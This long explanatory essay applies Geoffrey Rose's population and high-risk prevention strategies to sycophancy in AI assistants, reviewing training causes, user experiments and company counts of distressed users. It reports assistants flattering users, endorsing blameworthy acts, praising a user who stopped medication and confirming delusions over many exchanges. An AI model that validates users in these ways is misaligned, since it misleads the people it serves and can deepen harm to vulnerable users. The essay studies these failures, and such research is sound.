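# Population-wide and high-risk strategies for reducing the harms of sycophantic AI assistants

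## What are the two strategies, and how do they apply to sycophancy?

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to what people type. Hundreds of millions of people ask these assistants about work, health and private life.

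A company can reduce the harm from sycophancy in two broad ways, which public health would call population and high-risk strategies. A population strategy changes the model that all users get. A high-risk strategy looks for the people or conversations at greatest risk and protects only those. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) compared the two as ways of preventing heart disease and other common illnesses in *Sick individuals and sick populations*. No published work appears to apply his full comparison to sycophancy, so each extension from disease to chatbots is an inference.

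### Sycophancy and its origins

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel or a lapse and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One poster had gone to a park with friends, found no bins, and left the group's rubbish bags on a tree branch at the entrance. The forum blamed the poster, and one commenter said the lack of bins was deliberate (Fortune, 2026). Researchers gave the same story to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. Its reply began with "No", told the poster "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and blamed the park (Mountain View Voice, 2026).

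The same habit can be dangerous. In spring 2025 a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and begun a "spiritual awakening journey". ChatGPT's reply included "I am so proud of you" and "I honor your journey", according to CNN (2025). The story rests on the user's word, and OpenAI declined to comment on it to the BBC (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*).

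An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Sycophancy can also occur without a false claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term social sycophancy for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image, as in the park example.

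The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on user approval. After a model has learned from raw text and example answers, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second program called the reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies with high predicted scores. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that preference training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreement is associated with higher reward among the replies the model would already give, with the top-scoring replies weighted most. They then sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to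 each of a set of questions containing a user's error, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting more strongly for reward made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

However, training on human approval may be the smaller cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three benchmarks after every stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model, meaning a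 model trained only on raw text, deferred to claims that the user had put into the question. The base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version did. This difference between the two behaviours is unsettled, since the base models that Yang and colleagues tested did give up correct answers under pressure, and such results depend on how researchers stage a conversation with a model not yet trained to converse.

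Training on user approval may still contribute to sycophancy in commercial products. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI named a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as a likely contributor to the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. But a company that fixed only its preference data might still be left with most of the sycophancy.

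### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Doctors learn to ask why this patient got this disease at this time. Researchers answer that question by looking for differences between sick people and the healthy people around them. Rose also asked why a disease is common in one population and rare in another.

Rose's main illustration is a pair of curves showing the systolic blood pressure of middle-aged men, one for Kenyan nomads and one for London civil servants. Blood pressure varied about as much within each group, probably for much the same, mainly genetic, reasons, but the whole London curve was shifted toward higher pressures. A researcher could fully explain why one Londoner had higher pressure than another and still not know why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads. Rose called the reasons why particular individuals get a disease the causes of cases, and the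 reasons why it is more common in one population than another the causes of incidence, where incidence is the rate at which new cases arise.

The two can differ completely when everyone shares an exposure. If every person smoked twenty cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, every standard study would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. In one sense that would be right, because only susceptibility would then separate those who fell ill from those who did not. Rose also gave a real example. Within Scotland, where all the water is soft, researchers could find no relation between soft water and a town's cardiovascular death rate. Across Britain, where water varies, the correlation was strong (r = −0.67). Marmot's commentary on Rose's paper, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, adds figures from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together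 explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

Users of a single assistant are in a similar position to Rose's Scots. Suppose a researcher compares ChatGPT users who went through a psychotic crisis with users who did not. The comparison could identify earlier mental illness, isolation, youth or long hours of use as risk factors. But sycophancy would be very hard to detect, however much it had contributed, because both groups talked to the same model. Readers might well conclude that the problem lay with a few fragile people. Asking users would not help much either, since participants in the research that Stanford University (2026) summarised rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective.

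The parallel with water is imperfect, because exposure varies somewhat from user to user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Assistants now often carry such profiles from one chat to the next. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used simulated users, some healthy and some with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis, who approached chatbots with the same six kinds of intent. The healthy users drew significantly less concerning behaviour from the chatbots. So the people most susceptible to bad replies may also receive more of them, and researchers who studied only one assistant's users would tend to attribute the whole difference between them to the users themselves. *Technological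 folie à deux* (2025) places the danger in the interaction itself, a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's cognitive biases reinforce each other.

Researchers have to compare populations or periods to see an exposure that everyone shares. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose treating AI as an exposure in the epidemiologist's sense and borrow a distinction from air pollution research. Ambient exposure reaches people whether or not they choose it, as when an algorithm ranks their news. Personal exposure comes from direct use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. A sycophantic assistant has features of both (this classification is an inference). People choose to open the chat, but the company decides how agreeable the model will be, and Parikh and colleagues note that a single model update can alter exposure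 for millions at once. They also note that when a platform changes its safety filters, researchers can compare health before and after, much as they would after a new tobacco law.

They also warn against relying too heavily on pollution as a model, because AI can help as well as harm, and moderate use might be beneficial even if heavy use is harmful. The companies hold most of the records that would settle these questions. Those records cover only people who use the product, which Parikh and colleagues liken to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone.

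### Shifting the curve or cutting off its end

Each kind of cause has its own kind of prevention. The high-risk strategy screens a population for the most susceptible people and offers them protection. Rose described its aim as something like truncating the risk distribution, removing the high-risk end and leaving the rest unchanged. The population strategy tries to shift the whole distribution towards lower risk. In Marmot's example, advising families to boil their water belongs to the high-risk strategy, while engineering a clean supply for the village belongs to the population strategy.

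Rose saw several advantages in the high-risk strategy. The help suits the person who gets it, and both patient and doctor have a reason to take it seriously. In his trial among London civil servants, his team screened some 20,000 men, selected about 1,500 smokers with further signs of risk, and counselled a random half of them. He reported excellent results, which he attributed to the men knowing they had a special reason to stop smoking. The strategy also makes good use of scarce resources by concentrating them where need is greatest. If a treatment has the same side effects for everyone, the balance of benefit over harm is best in those with the most to gain.

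Against this he set the cost of screening, which has to be repeated as people change and tends to attract those least at risk. The strategy is also palliative. It leaves the cause alone, so each generation brings a new set of susceptible people to find. It asks people to eat or drink differently from their friends, which few manage for long. His weightiest objection was that prediction is poor and that most cases arise elsewhere. He took the example of Down's syndrome, where the risk rises steeply with the mother's age:

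| Mother's age | Share of all births | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of all Down's syndrome births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 30–34 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 35–39 | 5% | 3.7 | 16% |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 13.1 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 34.6 | 2% |

Of every 100,000 births, about 78,000 are to mothers under 30, and at 0.7 per thousand they produce some 55 cases. Mothers aged 40 and over have 1,000 of the births and about 14 cases, because their individual risk is far higher. The oldest mothers face roughly fifty times the risk of the youngest, but there are too few of them to affect the total much. Preventing every case among mothers aged 40 and over would still leave 87% of cases. In Rose's words, "a large number of people at a small risk" may produce more disease than a small number at high risk. He thought this pattern was common, but it is not universal. Whether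 it holds depends on the concentration of cases, which is the share of all serious harm that arises in the high-risk group.

The population strategy, by contrast, addresses the root causes of a problem. Its potential can be surprisingly large. Using data from the Framingham study of heart disease in one American town, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to a fall of about 30% in the deaths attributable to blood pressure. Once a healthier habit has become the norm, people no longer need to be persuaded to adopt it.

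The great weakness of the population strategy is what Rose called the prevention paradox. A measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person in it, since most of them would have been fine anyway. People therefore have little reason to take part, and doctors have little reason to press them, because patients seldom thank them for prevention. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John describes an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway when the police could have gone after boy-racers. John attributes this to a moral conflict rather than confusion, because people have one moral reason to help those in most danger and another to do the most good overall, and no calculation removes either.

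When each person benefits only slightly, a small risk can cancel the benefit, so Rose distinguished two kinds of mass prevention. The first removes an abnormal exposure, as when people stop smoking or a city cleans its air, and Rose allowed it some presumption of safety. The second leaves the cause in place and adds something protective, such as a vaccine or a drug. Rose held that anyone proposing such an addition must produce adequate evidence that it is safe. He had in mind clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved.

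### The two strategies in an assistant

For an assistant, the population strategy means changing the model itself through different training data, a different reward, or new standing instructions that apply in every chat. This reduces one of the drawbacks Rose identified, the difficulty of motivating people, because users don't have to alter their habits or even know about the change. In that respect it is more like a clean water supply than a campaign about diet. The company needs the motivation instead, because it has to give up replies that its customers rate more highly.

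Rose thought of removal as a return to biological normality. A language model has no such state to return to, so taking out a reward for flattery isn't clearly a removal rather than an addition. Even the three base models that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 59% and 78% on a benchmark that counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, each higher than its own finished version. Training can also overshoot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have a separate category, inappropriate pushback, for a model that strongly challenges a valid claim, and a model that did this to everyone would be a new exposure. The presumption of safety is therefore weaker here than for giving up cigarettes, and a change that reaches every user needs testing for small harms.

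High-risk measures are additions almost by definition. Typically, a classifier, a model that sorts messages or account data into categories such as "possible self-harm", flags a case. The company may then show a helpline number or route the conversation to a different, more cautious model. Under Rose's rule, whoever proposes such a system bears the burden of proof.

"High risk" can also describe a person, a conversation or a topic. A high-risk person, or vulnerable user, is more likely than most to come to serious harm, for example because of psychosis, suicidal thinking, isolation or young age. A conversation can be high-risk whoever is having it, such as one about stopping medication. As for topics, Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quotes on a weblog, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but 38% of those on spirituality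 and 25% of those on relationships.

The choice matters because the three identify different cases. In the audit with simulated users, those with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received less concerning replies, except when they asked for something that deepened their dependence or planned a risky action. A system that used only diagnoses would treat all of those chats alike, while one that used only the conversation would miss the information a diagnosis adds. Targeting a topic doesn't require judging individual users, since the company can retrain the model on relationship advice for everyone at once. This is a population strategy because it changes the model for all users, but it resembles a high-risk strategy in focusing on an area where problems are more likely.

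Any attempt to single out people or conversations depends on four quantities, which a heart disease study in Rose's paper illustrates. About 4% of the men in the study had a heart attack over five years. This is the base rate, the share of the whole group with the condition that the test looks for. The study flagged 2% of the men as being at especially high risk because they had early signs of heart disease together with other risk factors. Of those men, 22% went on to have a heart attack. This is the positive predictive value, or precision, the share of flagged people who are cases. They accounted for 12% of all the heart attacks, which is the sensitivity, or recall, the share of cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. Rose did not list it, but his other figures imply that it was about 98%.

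Despite that 98%, nearly four in five of the flagged men had no heart attack in those years, and the test missed seven in eight heart attacks. For assistants, the base rate also depends on whether we count people or conversations. Even a very vulnerable user has many harmless conversations about recipes and homework, so the share of conversations that are dangerous may be far lower than the share of people who are vulnerable. A classifier's precision in flagging people therefore does not carry over to flagging conversations, or the reverse.

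Rose thought many diseases would long continue to need both strategies, and that the two seldom had to compete. But he believed discovering and controlling the causes of incidence should always come first, since "if causes can be removed, susceptibility ceases to matter." He called protecting susceptible people "an interim expedient", necessary for as long as those causes remained unknown or beyond control.

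## Does sycophancy harm ordinary users?

The case for changing the model for everyone is strongest if sycophancy does some harm to people in general. If it harmed only users who were already ill or isolated, a company could protect those users and leave the model unchanged for everyone else. The best-known evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who measured how often assistants side with users and then tested how this affects people. They reported two experiments in 2025 and added a third in the final version, published in *Science* in March 2026.

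### How often assistants take the user's side

The researchers gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, three sets of text. The first held 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or an advice column. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the poster. The third held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. For each set they calculated an action endorsement rate, which is the number of replies that explicitly approved of the user's action divided by the number that explicitly approved or disapproved.

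Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models 87% on average, which is 48 points more and over twice as often. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate there is zero because the researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models affirmed 47% of the harmful statements, which had no human replies for comparison. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

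The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the replies. The researchers dropped those that answered the question without judging the action, because human raters could not reliably agree on which of them implied approval. By the counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, such replies made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests and 68% of the human answers. When all replies are counted, the models openly endorsed the action about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The models still endorsed about twice as often, but the gap falls from 48 points to 13.

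Leading AI assistants still slant their advice towards the user's view, but they seem to reverse it less often. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 opening messages to 102 models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, chose everyday questions on which a model had a firm opinion, then told it that the user preferred the opposite. The 17 models switched sides in 5% to 56% of cases, but none of the eight closed commercial models did so in more than 17.5%.

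### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. In one dispute, the narrator announces a pregnancy at a family Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or blamed them, as the forum had.

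In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups in points on a seven-point scale, with the percentage change in brackets.

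| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 (+62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (+43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (+25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read. Neither a friendlier style nor the label "AI" changed the effects significantly, although people trusted a reply less when they thought a machine had written it.

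Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the analysis was exploratory and the recipients were fictional.

One likely reason for these results is that the sycophantic model rarely mentioned how the other person might see things. In the live chat, it did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical version did so much more often. People still liked the sycophantic version better. They rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

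### Is almost anyone susceptible?

Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the effect came only from a few gullible or lonely people. If it had, a company could have aimed its protection at them, so this finding matters for the choice between the two strategies. The effect barely changed when the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI, and few traits changed how strongly people responded. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more. A favourable attitude to AI strengthened the effect in one experiment with imagined disputes, but not reliably in the live chat. The researchers conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible, not only the vulnerable groups that earlier work described.

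This is partly right. The effect doesn't require a diagnosis, since it appeared in a broad sample of online participants with an average age of 38. But the average effect doesn't show how many people were affected. The one-point rise in the live chat could mean that everyone rose by one point, or that a third rose by three and the rest didn't change. Comparing participants by trait would reveal the second pattern only if the researchers had measured the right trait, and their questionnaires covered demographics, personality and experience of AI rather than psychosis, suicidal thinking or loneliness. An experiment also needs many more people to detect a difference in responsiveness than to detect the effect itself, so a sample of 800 could miss a moderate difference.

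The outcomes were also mild. The main one was an intention to make amends, which people reported minutes after a single session. For the live chat, the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts in which either side might have a point, so a person who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct. The results don't bear directly on delusions or suicide, which researchers have to study through chat logs and case records.

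A bigger problem is that the comparison group talked to a model instructed to find their behaviour unjustified. The gap between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and condemnation, which the experiment cannot separate. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and report that people often read neutral replies as tacit approval. They also fed the same live conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users' actions at rates close to those of the sycophantic version. The sycophantic version therefore resembles a real product, but no company would sell the model it was compared with.

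### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that whether a chatbot harms someone depends on what that person would have done without it. Someone upset after a quarrel might otherwise have phoned a friend or a spouse, but friends take sides too, and may even be more sycophantic than the chatbot. The humans in the 49% comparison were Reddit strangers and advice columnists, who don't risk losing a friend by disagreeing.

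Tappin draws an analogy with drug trials, where the same drug can look good against a placebo and useless against an existing treatment. In a loneliness experiment he cites, 15 minutes of conversation with an early GPT model reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. He argues that the *Science* experiments cannot show whether people who take their quarrels to a chatbot end up worse off than they would have been without it, but he does not argue that sycophancy is harmless.

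The objection is sound if the question is whether chatbots are bad for society, but it has less force for a company deciding how agreeable its model should be. That company's users will talk to an assistant either way, so the alternative to a sycophantic assistant is a less sycophantic one. Tappin himself accepts that the study is well designed to compare more sycophantic AI with less. The company needs a fairer version of that comparison, in which the less sycophantic model is one it might actually release.

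The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann allows both comparisons. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest a sum of money, or what tax a household owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first chatted for about three minutes with one of two assistants. One imitated ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both assistants were sycophantic, with 62% of the ordinary version's arguments and 77% of the other version's supporting the person's leaning.

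Chatting with the ordinary assistant brought people who leaned towards a high number and people who leaned towards a low one closer together. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean, the two groups should have moved further apart. Without a chat, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). The assistant lowered the high-leaning group's average by 0.11 and raised the low-leaning group's by 0.10, shrinking the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

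The more sycophantic assistant shrank the gap by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This illustrates Tappin's point, because the extra sycophancy did no detectable damage compared with having no assistant, yet it removed most of the effect of having an ordinary one. That is a loss only if the effect was worth having. It probably was on tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary assistant improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. On matters of taste or generosity, a move towards the middle isn't obviously an improvement.

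Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, participants who seldom used AI moved less from their initial leaning. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment, in which people called the sycophantic version objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one. Perhaps people discount flattery more readily when it is about an investment than when it is about a fight with their sister. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects in areas closer to people's identity, and none of their tasks involved a real relationship.

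Jiang and colleagues cite another experiment with a similar result, in which Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that extra sycophancy in an AI's replies significantly shifted the choices people made with its help. The shift alone does not show harm, since people may have moved towards better options.

### Weeks of use

People use assistants repeatedly, so a single session might understate or exaggerate the effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with an assistant that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, while a control group used none. The topics tended to be doubtful plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. The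 researchers made the neutral version by removing validating language from each reply in a second step. This version is much closer to a product that a company could release than a model instructed to condemn.

The effects were small against that fairer comparison. On a seven-point scale, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Their preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI was also 0.37 points weaker. Both results come from weekly surveys, which the group without AI did not take, so they do not answer Tappin's question. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, while the advice measure was one of four main outcomes. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other three, which were intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people and rating oneself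 above average. People in the sycophantic group also did not spend less time with others.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that flattery might lower satisfaction by turning people against those they had quarrelled with, so they tested this in a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic assistant had not made participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one had. These measures differ from asking people whether they were in the right, so the finding doesn't overturn the *Science* results. But it suggests that a good part of the large gap in those experiments came from the effect of the critical responses.

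Comparison with the AI may better explain the drop in satisfaction. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the difference was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single chat had a similar effect. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

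As in the *Science* study, the effects were not concentrated in an obvious group. People with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice were not significantly more affected on the main outcomes. The result for social networks is the most useful here because isolation is one of the traits a high-risk strategy would use to identify people. Ibrahim and colleagues describe their findings as lasting effects on "the median user", but the data don't quite show that, because an average drop of 0.19 points could come from a slight dip in everyone or from a drop of nearly two points in one person in ten.

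When 500 other people tried all three kinds of assistant, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The two results are compatible if people want about as much validation as current products already give them.

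Other research on repeated use adds little evidence so far that sycophancy harms ordinary users. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which people with a sycophantic assistant increasingly used it to answer subjective questions about their own lives. That rise was statistically significant and the rise among people with a balanced assistant was not, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.99). *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Its evidence comes from 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. The study concerns companionship rather than sycophancy, and without random assignment, the link may partly reflect unhappy people turning to chatbots.

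### How large the average harm is

The experiments show only that sycophantic assistants do modest harm on average compared with less sycophantic ones. People who discuss a quarrel with a flattering model end up more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise than people who discuss one with a critical model. After three weeks, users of a flattering model are also slightly less satisfied with human company than users of a neutral one. None of these experiments shows that sycophancy leaves the average user worse off than having no assistant, and for some decisions an ordinary, mildly sycophantic assistant seems to help.

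Small average effects can still matter, as Rose argued, and Ibrahim and colleagues make the same argument about products with hundreds of millions of users. But Rose could estimate the effect of lower blood pressure on deaths from a curve based on the Framingham data, and nobody has yet drawn such a curve for sycophancy. A drop of a fifth of a point in satisfaction might mean a few more broken friendships per thousand users, or none, and the experiments provide no way to estimate the number.

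## How concentrated is the severe harm?

Psychosis and suicide are too rare to study in experiments with one or two thousand people, so the evidence on them comes from company counts, chat logs, clinical records and a mathematical model.

A high-risk strategy needs cases to be concentrated among people who can be recognised before the harm occurs. A small number of victims is not enough. Lottery winnings, for example, go to very few players, but nobody can pick them out beforehand.

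### Users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated what share of its users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The head counts below are those shares multiplied by the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 1.2 billion users | Share of messages |
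|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several of these signs, so the total is between 1.8 million people, if the groups overlap completely, and 4.4 million, if they don't overlap at all. These figures assume that rates from October 2025 still hold. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and it accepts some false alarms to catch enough true cases.

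The figures count people in distress, not people the assistant harmed. Any group of a billion people includes many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and chatbots may have helped some of them. To estimate harm from the figures, we would need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly to these users and how often a bad reply made them worse. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesirable replies by 65 to 80%, but it did not say how common those replies had been in ordinary use or how often they had made users worse.

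A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, they would remain 0.07% of users. If different people showed them each week, the total would reach 3.6% after 52 weeks. The yearly figure is probably much nearer 0.07%, since psychotic episodes usually last longer than a week. This matters because a company could learn to recognise a stable group, but would have no history to help it recognise new people who were only briefly in trouble.

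### Mild and severe distortion

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what the assistant did as well as the state its users were in. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service over one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out chats where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as most coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest.

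The measure closest to sycophancy was reality distortion potential, which rated a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. The rating was mild if Claude let a minor error pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. Anthropic found severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), moderate cases in about 1 in 245, and mild cases in about 1 in 60.

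There were therefore about 27 milder cases for every severe one. Rose's figures on Down's syndrome show a similar pattern, with few cases at the dangerous end and many elsewhere, but Rose counted the same outcome at every level of risk, whereas these conversations differ in how much damage they can do. Severe conversations would account for most of the harm only if they did, on average, more than 27 times as much damage as milder ones. That is quite possible, because leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected may do no harm, while confirming a delusion can lead to divorce or death.

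Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, while outright fabrication was rare. One group of users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. They kept asking Claude whether they were crazy, and over dozens of exchanges it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for validation and built on it, and the distortion grew during most of these conversations. Anthropic therefore calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient".

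Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user adopting a false belief and acting on it. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, about a tenth as many as had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The true rate is probably higher, since people can act on a false belief without telling Claude. Most of those affected kept their false beliefs, and in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who don't know they have been harmed won't report it, so studies that depend on volunteers will miss them.

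About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user, the more often Claude's replies had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and the more often that potential seemed to become real. This favours a high-risk strategy, but the correlation does not show what share of severe cases involved severely vulnerable users. Conversations with these users were about four times as common as conversations with severe reality distortion potential, so they could include nearly all of the severe distortion cases or only a few percent.

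The researchers also rated each conversation in isolation and did not follow users from one to the next, so the rate of 1 in 1,300 is equally consistent with severe conversations being spread across many users or concentrated in a few. Suppose that everyone has ten conversations a week. If the severe ones occurred at random, about a third of users would have at least one within a year. If they came only from people for whom every second conversation was severe, about one user in 650 would account for all of them. The first case would favour changing the model for everyone, while the second would favour finding those few users.

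The rate is also approximate. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, so if the model rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the cases rated severe.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) selected people who had come to harm for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they collected chat logs through a survey, personal referrals and the Human Line Project, a support community for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which left 19 people's logs containing 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Nine logs included pseudoscientific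 theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether AI is sentient. One participant died by suicide.

The researchers wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots said, and had Google's Gemini model apply them message by message. Six of the codes counted as sycophancy:

- repeating the user's points back to signal understanding
- endorsing the user's views
- explaining away contrary evidence
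- saying that other people admire the user
- giving the user or the chat historic or cosmic significance
- claiming to understand the user as nobody else does

At least one of these appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages by one of the paper's counts and more than 80% by another. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of messages.

The overall percentage is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because one of the codes, repeating people's points back to them, also describes good listening. That code alone applied to 36.3% of the messages. Gemini agreed with the human majority on about 78% of a test sample. A larger problem is the lack of a comparison group, so nobody knows how often the same codes would appear in contented users' chats. Even if they appeared just as often, sycophancy could still have contributed to the delusions, as in Rose's example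 of a population where everyone smokes. A comparison would also show which behaviours, perhaps the talk of cosmic significance, distinguish dangerous conversations.

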